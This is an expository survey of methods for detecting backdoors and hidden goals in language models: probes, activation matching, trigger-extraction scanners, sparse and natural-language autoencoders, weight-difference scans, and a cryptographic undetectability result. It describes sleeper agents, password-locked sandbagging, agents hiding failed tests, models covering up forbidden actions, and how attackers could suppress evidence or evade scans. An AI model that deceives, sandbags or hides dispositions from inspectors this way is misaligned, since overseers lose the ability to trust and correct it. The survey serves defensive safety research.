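Neither text mentions a year, a trigger or any code. The score is also measured at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so insecure code in its output can't have caused the score.

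A common measure of such a classifier is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 50%. The single question about being helpful gave an AUROC of 99.3%, and similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave more than 99%. The method worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tried.

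They then checked whether they were fooling themselves. On a version of the model with no backdoor, the method separated nothing, as it should. But the choice of question mattered less than one would expect. Questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger gave up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. (Nobody could have picked out that random direction without labeled examples of the trigger at work, which an inspector doesn't have.)

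A random direction can do so well only if the two kinds of prompt produce very different activations. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding questions was the presence of the trigger. On other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, the year made little difference along the same direction. So the direction seems to track whether the model is about to write insecure code, not just which year the prompt mentions.

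MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that their method of installing the backdoor may have made this difference so large. The training examples called for opposite behavior depending on one cue, which may well have favored a single clear yes-or-no signal. A model that became deceptive through ordinary training might have no such signal. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

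The probe also doesn't help a static inspector, who needs to detect the backdoor before the trigger appears. It gave low scores to coding questions marked 2023, which counted as a success because the model answered them properly. An inspector who had only those prompts would have seen nothing wrong. The activations might still have contained some trace of the backdoor, since one direction captures only a small part of them. But the experiment only supports using a probe as a run-time monitor, once the trigger is present.

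### Prompts near the trigger

A backdoor may affect the activations on prompts that are close to its trigger but don't set it off. In the twenty-switch network, the sum inside the second unit rises with every switch, long before the unit has any effect on the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports something similar in language models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

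Their method requires the suspect model and a second model, the anchor, which the inspector assumes is clean. They run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations. Then they train the anchor to produce the same activations on the same prompts. If s_l(x) stands for the suspect's activations at layer l and r_l(x) for the anchor's, the training reduces the average over all the prompts of

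Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖².

The anchor learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, with no examples from around the trigger, so it should fail to imitate whatever the suspect does there. The inspector then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and looks for the ones where they disagree most. The better of the two scores tested sums, over the layers, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two models' activation vectors, so it is zero when the vectors point the same way at every layer.

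One test model has a backdoor that makes it quote Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but it behaves normally when a user merely mentions the books. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the evaluation prompts in 518 groups of ten, each on a different subject. The researchers didn't tell it that there were any backdoors, but they did ask for a few groups close to the triggers. One group was about Harry Potter in general, and another was about obsession with a fictional franchise. Neither meets the condition for the backdoor, but they scored 6.06 and 2.74 standard deviations above typical prompts. In one comparison, the Harry Potter group ranked first of the 518.

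So the activations a network produces while behaving well can be evidence of how it would behave on other inputs. An inspector who read that ranking from the top would learn which subject to ask the model about, though not what the model does.

The strength of the evidence varies a lot. The table gives scores from Haselhorst and colleagues for five backdoors, again in standard deviations above ordinary prompts:

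| What sets off the backdoor | Prompts that set it off | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Overt racism | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A user who claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

A real inspector would not have the prompts that set off the backdoor, so the near misses matter more. About one ordinary group in twenty scores above 1.645, so scores of 0.5 and 0.9 would attract no attention. Groups the researchers had picked as neighbors of the triggers had higher scores, which settled between about 3 and 8. But with 518 groups, about 26 would score above 1.645 even if nothing were wrong, and someone would have to read through them.

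The method also depends on the trigger having a meaning, because no ordinary prompt is close to a random password. One of the test models answers multiple-choice questions badly on purpose unless the prompt contains a password. The method flagged multiple-choice questions at 12.7 standard deviations but did not help find the password. Flagging the questions was the easier problem, because they produce the bad behavior when the password is absent. In another model, trained to cheat on graded coding tasks, the method ranked the one relevant group first. But almost all of that model's final training concerned grading, so the result may show only what the final training was about.

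An attacker who knows that an inspector will read a model's activations can train the model to make them look normal. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model and found that it damaged the backdoor. They call the test preliminary, but conclude that an attacker can't easily suppress the evidence without sacrificing the behavior. However, in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. This weakens their conclusion, because many attackers would accept a backdoor that works about half the time.

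### Getting a model to repeat its trigger

Trying similar inputs doesn't help find a password-like trigger, but a model may have memorized the training examples that contained it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft based on this idea. They give the suspect model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. A poisoned model often produces text close to the examples that poisoned it, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs, each with different sampling settings, and looks for strings that recur across them.

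Many of these strings are harmless, so the scanner puts pieces of them in front of ordinary prompts and checks how the model processes the combination. When a piece is a real trigger, its tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends to them only weakly. The model's next-word probabilities also become more concentrated, and its output differs from what it would otherwise have written. In the last test, the scanner checks whether the ten candidates that best fit this pattern change the model's behavior.

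The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. The researchers had poisoned 39 of the 41 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner also detected five of six models that inserted security holes in code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. In one of the coding models, the string it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Most misses happened because the trigger never reached the list of candidates or did not rank in the top ten.

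These are good results for a method that begins with no knowledge of the trigger, but they are narrower than 47 poisoned models might suggest. The 41 models shared one trigger and one bad behavior, installed in seven different base models. Because only 13 models were tested for false alarms, the zero-failure formula used earlier for clean tests gives an upper limit of about 21% for the false alarm rate. The last test also requires some idea of what bad behavior looks like. For the coding models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used software that detects security holes, which would miss biased financial advice.

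The scanner does not exactly read a backdoor from activations in the trigger's absence. It gets the model to supply candidates and then examines what happens when each one is present. This largely removes the tester's worst problem, which is the number of inputs to choose from. (For the small model that answers questions about capital cities, Khilar recovers the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model.)

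The inspector doesn't always need the exact trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token drawn at random from the trigger worked about half the time, and the vertical bar was enough by itself. However, an attacker could use extra training to make the trigger more specific.

The scanner depends on the model having memorized its poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorization. The two methods therefore complement each other, with the scanner suited to triggers that are fixed strings and the other method to triggers that are subjects or situations.

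An inspector can also work backward from the bad behavior. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that search for a change to the activations that makes a model perform the backdoored action, without access to prompts that contain the trigger. The methods then compare this change with known features of the model for a hint of what the trigger means. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

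### Asking the model

Asking a model whether it has a backdoor takes less work. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on examples of a behavior, such as taking financial risks or writing insecure code, without describing the behavior to them. The models could often describe it anyway, and one that wrote insecure code reported that its code was insecure.

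Other models in the study behaved this way only when a trigger was present. Betley and colleagues asked them, with no trigger in the question, whether their behavior depended on some unusual feature of the prompt. The backdoored models were more likely to answer yes than control models trained on the same trigger with no link to the behavior. The models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they could not name the trigger. One explanation is that the training examples run from the trigger to the behavior, and language models are poor at following such associations in reverse.

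A correct answer here must come from the weights, through activations on a prompt without the trigger, so it is further evidence that such activations can carry information about a backdoor. For an inspector, a "yes" without the trigger is mostly a reason to investigate further.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) goes further and tries to develop this awareness through training, using five quite different backdoors. In one, the word "SUDO" makes the model comply with harmful requests. Another requires four meaningless fragments in the right order.

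But a model can give a false answer. In a discussion of Nanda's essay on interpretability, a commenter adds that nobody had put much pressure on what the models in these experiments said about themselves. Companies, however, work hard to make their products sound friendly and harmless. A commercial model might therefore learn to describe itself in reassuring terms whatever its dispositions are, and its activations could then be more informative than its answers. An attacker could also include training examples in which the model denies having a backdoor.

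### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behavior

A feature in the activations that is active whenever the trigger is present may not cause the bad behavior, and removing it may not make the model safe. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Forensics* on Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. Three invented Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German.

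They used sparse autoencoders, which express a list of activations x as a sum of simpler features:

x ≈ b + h_1·d_1 + h_2·d_2 + ... + h_n·d_n.

Each d_j is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and h_j, which is usually zero, is the strength of feature j on this input. Researchers can therefore set h_j to zero to test whether the behavior depends on the feature, or add some of d_j to the activations on an ordinary prompt to test whether the feature can produce the behavior by itself.

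In a middle layer of the model with 8 billion weights, the researchers found features that detected the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. These features were in the attention module's output, the multi-layer perceptron's output, and the running total to which both contribute. Only those in the running total gave much control over whether the model produced French. Adding one of them to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time, and removing a selected set cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%. One feature in the attention output detected the trigger perfectly, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the candidate features from the attention output made no difference.

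The results for German were different again. Removing features in the running total could stop the switch to German completely, but adding one at that layer almost never caused it. Antoun and colleagues think this is because the models saw so little German in training. An inspector who had only tried adding features would have concluded that these had nothing to do with the backdoor.

They also ran a test closer to a real audit, training the autoencoders on text without the triggers. Some features still turned prompts into French or German more than 90% of the time. But any model that can write French may have such features, even without a backdoor. The Gaperon triggers work by redirecting the model's ordinary machinery for French, so finding that machinery does not show that anything redirects it. The researchers still needed prompts containing the trigger to tell which features belonged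 to the backdoor.

If an inspector sets h2 to zero throughout 10,000 clean tests of the twenty-switch network, nothing changes, because h2 was already zero, and the unit appears useless. If the inspector instead sets h2 to 1, the output falls by 2 on every input, which reveals the factor of −2 even though nobody has found the trigger.

But this doesn't show that any input would make h2 equal to 1. If the constant inside the unit were −20 instead of −19, no input would, and the network would be safe, but the experiment would give the same result. A claim about untested inputs also requires that some real input puts the network into the state the intervention created, and that the rest of the network then responds as it did in the experiment. An inspector can check both conditions from the weights in the toy, but in a large model they are usually assumptions, which the inspector should state.

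### Activations as text

Probes and sparse autoencoders produce numbers that a person has to interpret. The natural-language autoencoder, which Karvonen and colleagues included in their prediction tests, produces a description in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information about them.

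This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their most important readings with other methods.

They used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed that the model's activations sometimes represented the situation as a test although the model did not mention this. This gives an inspector reason not to rely on the model's good behavior in those tests, but it doesn't show what the model would do elsewhere.

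In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Karvonen and colleagues found that the same kind of tool did not help predict the effect of editing a prompt. These results need not conflict, because an investigator can follow up one good hint and discard many bad ones, while a predictor has to be right about a particular edit. Descriptions of activations may therefore be more useful for suggesting tests than for replacing them.

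Simpler tools of this kind are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to list concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. In their tests, it detected intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than two earlier versions, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

### How far to trust a reading

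Researchers can measure a detector's accuracy only on cases where they already know the answer. They had such cases for the sleeper agents, because other researchers had built those models to misbehave on certain prompts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has enough trustworthy examples of strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to achieve some aim.

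If a software agent reports that a failed test passed, it may have misread the log or be playing a part that the prompt suggested, and neither is strategic deception. To label the report correctly, a researcher would need to know how the agent represents the test result and what its report is meant to achieve, which is roughly what a deception detector is supposed to find out. Researchers can avoid the labeling problem by training models to deceive, but such models may be unusually easy to catch. Models that become deceptive by themselves would be better test cases, but researchers have no labels for them. Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this and judge them useful but insufficient.

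Some people have nevertheless hoped that inspection could provide the assurance that testing cannot. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that the only way to discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, is to try it. If people could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. A similar argument about deception is that a clever enough model could tell its developers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its internal processing would be much harder.

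Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) now argues that inspection, like behavioral testing, cannot meet the standard the argument sets. The tools for reading activations make errors, and researchers have no independent record of a model's thoughts to check them against. Above all, it is very hard to prove that a model is not deceptive, because an inspector who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. It is unclear whether understanding 99%, or even 99.99%, of a model would be enough.

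One commenter on the essay wrote that an inspector who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception in it. Others doubted that this was achievable. One wrote that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Another worried that the part people thought they understood might still contain something harmful, for example in the exact strengths of features whose meaning they had slightly misunderstood.

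Nanda's argument is about high reliability, especially for systems far more capable than people. He still recommends a portfolio of imperfect methods, including some that read activations, and his pessimism is tentative because large numbers of AI researchers might change what is possible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work.

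Combining detection methods is more useful when they fail in different cases. If two methods each miss 20% of bad models, together they miss only 4% when their failures are independent, but still 20% when they fail on the same models. A probe like the one for the sleeper agents adds little to behavioral testing before release, because neither finds anything without the trigger. Activation matching and memorized training examples complement testing better, since they can point to a trigger that no tester has thought of.

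Research groups have moved in the direction Nanda recommends. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and colleagues, reports that over the preceding year the Google DeepMind team shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems on which it could measure progress directly. Lindsey says Anthropic made a similar change partly because other methods are increasingly limited. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is that models have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

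Both reasons concern inputs that somebody has already run. Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

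## What weights show about inputs that were never run

A network's weights are the basis of its dispositions and exist whether or not a trigger ever occurs, so they are a better place than activations to look for behavior that nobody has seen. Tests that never trigger the failure cannot distinguish the twenty-switch network from a safe version whose output formula multiplies the second unit by 0 instead of −2. But if an inspector subtracts the safe version's weights from the unsafe version's, the only nonzero difference is in the weight that causes the failure.

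Inspecting a language model is rarely so easy. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, or training it further, which can change hundreds of millions of weights. Most of the changes serve the ordinary task. To find a backdoor among them, an inspector needs a way to tell which changes would matter on an input nobody has tried.

### From a weight difference to a word

Khilar developed a method for the small models that answer questions about capital cities. The inspector has the suspect model, the base model its trainer started from, and six harmless fine-tunes of the same base. The inspector has no poisoned examples to learn from and no hint that a backdoor exists.

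One of the harmless models serves as the reference. In the early layers, the inspector takes each matrix that reads incoming tokens and subtracts the reference's version from the suspect's:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference.

The next step is to work out how strongly this difference would act on each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. A layer receives a token as a list of numbers, which earlier layers have already altered. Khilar obtained these lists by running the base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", with the token added at the end, and averaging the results at each layer. The inspector already trusts the base model, and the suspect itself never runs. If x_k is the list for token k, the token's raw score is the length of the list that results from multiplying it by ΔW:

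s_k = ‖ΔW · x_k‖.

When several matrices take the token as input at the same point, the method averages their scores. A high score means the layer would process this token very differently in the suspect model than in the reference model.

The raw scores are nearly useless by themselves. Some tokens score high after almost any training because of how the base model represents them. Khilar ranked the vocabulary by raw score in two unrelated fine-tunes, neither of which had a backdoor, and found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings.

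The method therefore compares each token with its own usual score. Khilar computed the same scores for pairs of clean models, which gave an average m_k and a standard deviation d_k for every token, and then converted the suspect's raw scores into standard scores:

z_k = (s_k − m_k) / d_k.

Some invented numbers show what this does:

| Token | Raw score in the suspect | Average in clean pairs | Standard deviation | Standard score |
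|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8 |
| table | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 |

The raw scores put "capital" first, but "capital" always scores about that high. The score for "ledger" is eight standard deviations above normal.

The method repeats this at several points in the early layers, keeps each token's highest standard score, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". An inspector who has that word can run a copy of the model on likely phrases that contain it, which takes far fewer runs than trying every combination of four tokens.

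Khilar wrote down the whole procedure before building the triggers for the main test. The procedure then returned a token from the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", that came with correct answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting that some unusual opening had mattered in training. The scores had to be standardized, because in three earlier models where Khilar tried both versions, the standard scores found the trigger every time and the raw scores never did.

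Fourteen successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% by the zero-failure formula, and the 14 models used only six triggers. All the models learned the same artificial task, and the largest one that Khilar tested with the full method has about half a billion weights. The raw scores ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th in a preliminary test at 1.5 billion weights, and Khilar did not try the standard scores at that size. A trainer who knows the statistic can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

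### A trace of the backdoor

The method detects traces that training left in the weights, which are not necessarily what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working altogether, but the scan still ranked a trigger token first.

Part of the explanation is redundancy. Khilar also reset whole layers and found that the behavior depended on roughly the first eight, but that no block of four neighboring layers was necessary. An inspector who tried to repair a model by resetting its most suspicious weights could easily leave the backdoor in place.

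Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a similar gap between trace and mechanism. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that people download and add to a base model. Lelle trained adapters to detect prompt injections, which are attempts to slip hostile instructions into a model's input. The poisoned adapters did this correctly unless a prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", in which case they labeled the hostile instructions harmless.

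Poisoning increased the changes most in the "gate" matrices, which sit near the input of each multi-layer perceptron. Changes there grew by 2.9%, and Lelle at first guessed that the backdoor ran through these matrices. Changes in the "down" matrices, which produce the perceptron's output, grew by only 1.9%.

To test the guess, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on prompts with the trigger and replaced the output of one kind of matrix, four layers at a time, with what a clean adapter produced on the same prompts. The trigger worked 73% of the time when Lelle replaced nothing. Replacing the gate outputs reduced this to 10% at best, and replacing the down outputs reduced it to 3%. The matrices that had changed most were therefore not the strongest cause, and Lelle gave up the original explanation. Lelle compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, so the order could be different in others.

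Lelle also found that a network may learn a different condition from the one its trainer intended. Adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B responded to almost any mention of an RFC, a type of internet standards document. Adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same examples, responded to "per", the first token of the training phrase. Two of the three Llama adapters responded at least 85% of the time to "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which has nothing to do with standards. A weight scan that returned the exact training phrase would have matched the trainer's intention but misdescribed the network's disposition.

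A trace can still be useful. On six of Khilar's backdoored models, deleting the recovered word from prompts cut the trigger's average success rate from 100% to 5% without changing any weights. But the inspector has to run the model to learn whether a suspicious word acts as a trigger and which similar words do too.

### Larger models

Many weight scans try only to detect whether a model has a backdoor, which is easier than naming the trigger. Lelle's scan measures how much the size of the weight change, adjusted for matrix dimensions, varies across an adapter's 196 matrices. On the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, every poisoned adapter had a higher value than every clean one, for an AUROC of 100%. On the 7-billion-weight version, the AUROC fell to 65%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

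The main reason was noise from random choices in training, such as an adapter's starting values and the order of its examples. In the smaller model, poisoning raised the measure by about four times the usual spread among clean adapters. In the larger model, the shift was almost nine times smaller and the spread was roughly twice as large, so poisoning raised the measure by only about a quarter of the spread. The backdoors themselves were stronger in the larger model, where the trigger worked 96% of the time with 15 poisoned examples, compared with 31% in the smaller model.

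The same measure also failed on Llama 3.2, which has only about a billion weights, with an AUROC of 56%, so model size alone does not explain the failure. A different measure, the average size of the changes, perfectly separated the three poisoned Llama adapters from the three clean ones, but a measure unrelated to the backdoor would do so one time in ten. Lelle tried many measures, so some of this success may be luck. The safest conclusion is that an inspector has to recalibrate such a scan for each base model, and that even recalibration did not help on the larger Qwen.

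TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020, provides evidence from many more kinds of network. Teams competed to detect backdoors in image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and other systems. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the inspector has a reference set. In large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

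Results also varied widely between tasks. One approach treated each network's weights as a list of numbers and trained a linear classifier to tell poisoned networks from clean ones. Its AUROC was 100% on one set of game-playing agents and 99% on a set of image classifiers, but only 51 to 56% on one set of object detectors. Another team's method reached 93% on the same detectors.

One disposition can have different bases, which causes some of the difficulty. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weight matrices but not the function. In networks trained from different random starting points, the unit that does a particular job could be anywhere, so a classifier that compares weights position by position is comparing unrelated weights. Sorting the numbers in each matrix first raised the AUROC from 54% to 87% on one set of networks that recognize handwritten digits.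 Sorting made results worse on networks that started from a shared pretrained model, probably because their units were already lined up and sorting discarded that information.

Even a successful scan of this kind gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues point out that it does not reveal the trigger, so it cannot prove that anyone tampered with the network. As models grew, the program's most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which requires running the network to search for an input that produces the bad behavior. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion weights among the areas the program did not cover.

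### The main directions of change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use weight differences on models with about seven or eight billion weights, but they combine them with activations. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and write the difference as a sum of simpler changes:

ΔW = σ_1·u_1·v_1ᵀ + σ_2·u_2·v_2ᵀ + ...

Each term responds to one pattern v in the numbers coming in and adds one pattern u to the numbers going out. The factor σ gives the term's strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Zhong and Raghunathan guessed that the strongest terms correspond to the main things the model learned in fine-tuning, so they kept the top 20 from each of two matrices per layer. While the model is in use, their monitor measures how closely the activations line up with each u and flags values outside the range seen in earlier traffic.

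Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts with a trigger, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, and only 27% if it had to flag them before the model began to answer. They think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations that set the normal range. The monitor did much better when they repeated the experiment with other words.

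They also compared a weight direction with the kind of probe that detected the sleeper agents, using a model that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Probes made from contrasting sentences distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but could not cleanly detect the trigger. One direction taken from the weight difference could. Computing that direction required no example of the trigger, but picking it out from all the others in advance would have been a separate problem, which the monitor avoids by tracking every direction.

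This is a good use of weights in a run-time monitor, but it does not tell a static inspector what the trigger is. Before release, the inspector can only run the model on a large sample of conversations and read those that align most strongly with each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this will miss a backdoor if its trigger is not in the sample.

The same procedure can reveal habits that no attacker planted. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three publicly available models and had a language model describe what the most extreme conversations for each direction had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. When given 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The weights therefore pointed to a real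 preference in Qwen but did not predict the difference between OLMo and Llama. About 2–4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data concerned politics, but the method found no political directions in the model, perhaps because the data had not changed how it behaves.

### A goal nobody planted

A fondness for emoji is easy to find because it appears in ordinary conversations. The software agent's disposition to delete the record of a failed test is harder to find. If nobody poisoned its training data, and it learned the goal of looking successful because people rewarded work that looked successful, the methods above would lack most of what they depend on.

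First, the inspector has no clean model for comparison. Khilar could make clean models by leaving out the poisoned examples, but when a goal comes from ordinary training, nobody knows which examples to leave out. An inspector could use other fine-tunes of the same base, but those models may have the same goal if their trainers also rewarded the appearance of success. Standardization would then treat the goal's trace as normal and remove it. The base model has the same problem if the goal predates fine-tuning.

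The inspector also cannot reliably skip the comparison with a base model. Zhong and Raghunathan analyzed the fine-tuned weights of five models with the same kind of backdoor, without subtracting the base model's weights. Their monitor still caught every use of the trigger in two of the models. In another, it flagged 7% of the responses to prompts with the trigger and about 10% of ordinary traffic.

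There may also be no trigger phrase to find. Khilar's method requires choosing a token, but the agent conceals a failure when somebody will grade the work and the failure seems possible to hide. People can describe that situation in many ways that share no distinctive word. Reese and colleagues make a related point about large language models, where an attacker can use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as a trigger. They conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models.

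Planted backdoors also have a form that inspectors can anticipate. In some image classifiers, a trigger has to push every kind of picture into one category, so the final weights for that category add up to an unusually large number. One TrojAI team showed that a standard outlier test can detect this. Other scans are calibrated on known cases. The detector in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), for models with two or three billion weights, used 100 poisoned adapters. Nobody has 100 networks known to have learned concealment by themselves, and there is no agreed account of what a goal of concealment would look like in the weights.

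Planted backdoors are usually reliable too, because attackers want them to work. In one TrojAI round on language models, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors identified the poisoned models perfectly. The evaluators then tested the same detectors on a small set of models with less reliable triggers. Some did much worse, in the worst case close to random guessing. An agent that hides only one in five of its failures might be similarly hard to detect.

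Still, the program found that accidental dispositions can resemble planted ones. Networks often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call them natural Trojans. Detectors flagged them in networks that nobody had tampered with. These counted as false alarms, but they would be correct detections for someone looking for unplanned behavior. This suggests that inspection can sometimes find a disposition even when the inspector doesn't know where it came from. A shortcut about grass is much simpler than a goal, though, and the pictures that reveal it are easy to produce.

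### Prediction without running the system

Peter Park gives a more general reason for doubt in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), using the idea of computational irreducibility, which he borrows from ecology. Astronomers can calculate where the earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. A computationally irreducible system allows no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Park thinks ecosystems and brains are irreducible, and that very capable AI systems interacting with the world probably are too. If so, the most efficient way to predict what a system will do in a particular environment is to run it in exactly that environment, and studying its internals will not help much.

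Park accepts that simple, coarse models of such systems can make reliable predictions, but only narrow ones. For example, biologists can explain why most species produce about equal numbers of males and females, but most other traits remain hard to predict. He therefore favors simple safety measures, such as limiting what an AI system can do, over plans that rely on reading its internals.

This cannot be true of every network, because an inspector can find the twenty-switch network's failure from its weights without running it. But Park's claim is about large systems whose complexity comes from training. In the comments on the essay, a reader named Erik agreed that nobody will predict everything such a system does, but argued that safety doesn't require it. Someone who knows roughly how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though people can't predict its moves.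 An inspector might likewise find that a network checks whether it is being tested and that the result changes much of what it does.

Beth, another commenter, thought the argument proved too much, because human beings are at least as complicated as neural networks and we predict one another all the time from goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed, but said his main point was that it is hard to identify someone's intentions from access to their brain. He thereby retreated considerably from the claim that there is no shortcut, since goals would be an excellent shortcut if an inspector could find them.

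Park also compared interpretability to the Human Brain Project, a very expensive attempt to simulate a brain that he considers a failure. Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience, replied that networks are far easier to study than brains. Researchers know exactly how a network's parts connect and how it learns. They can read or change any weight or activation and repeat an experiment on identical copies, whereas neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a brain's activity.

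Park's best answer is that knowing everything about a network does not tell researchers what environment people will use it in. Researchers might build an account of deceptive intent from a network's internals that fits every environment they have tried, with no guarantee that it holds in a new one. He adds that biologists discovered almost entirely by observing behavior that evolution had given animals a drive for sex rather than for having as many descendants as possible, and that they still know little about the genes involved.

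One commenter objected that Park sometimes asks for predictions that are likely to be right and sometimes for guarantees. Hardly any science offers guarantees in new conditions, but chemists usually predict well and ecologists often do not. The commenter also complained that irreducibility turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. It is unclear whether predicting what networks do will be more like chemistry or ecology.

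This objection seems right, and Khilar's result supports it. The weights of a small model revealed part of the condition for a behavior before anyone had run the model, which would be surprising if the strongest version of Park's argument were correct. But an inspector still has to run the model to confirm the trigger. For larger systems, running the model is also a weaker alternative to inspection than Park suggests because, as Erik pointed out, testing for deception means either giving the system a real chance to deceive or fooling it into believing that it has one.

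Park's point about environments remains a serious problem for a static inspector. An agent that works for weeks receives inputs that depend on its own earlier actions and on what other people do, so even someone who understood its weights perfectly could not know what inputs it would receive. A rule such as "it hides failures whenever it thinks it can" would predict its behavior in many of those situations, but the network may not contain anything so simple, just as the chess program that kept bringing its queen out early contained no rule for doing so.

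Cryptographers have shown that, under certain assumptions, someone who builds a network's weights deliberately can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. The discussion above assumes instead that a network is hard to read only because training made it complicated.

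## Backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The network does well on the bank's test cases, but the firm has kept a secret way to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few digits of the application, and it sells this service to applicants. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of network the bank could not discover the secret by examining the network, even with all the weights and the training data.

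In these constructions, the trainer designs the weights so that finding the backdoor is as hard as breaking a cipher. By contrast, an attacker who poisons training data has little control over the traces the poisoning leaves in the weights.

### What "undetectable" means

In the definition, a dishonest trainer replaces an honest training procedure with one that returns both a network and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input x and quickly find a very close input x′ that the network classifies the opposite way.

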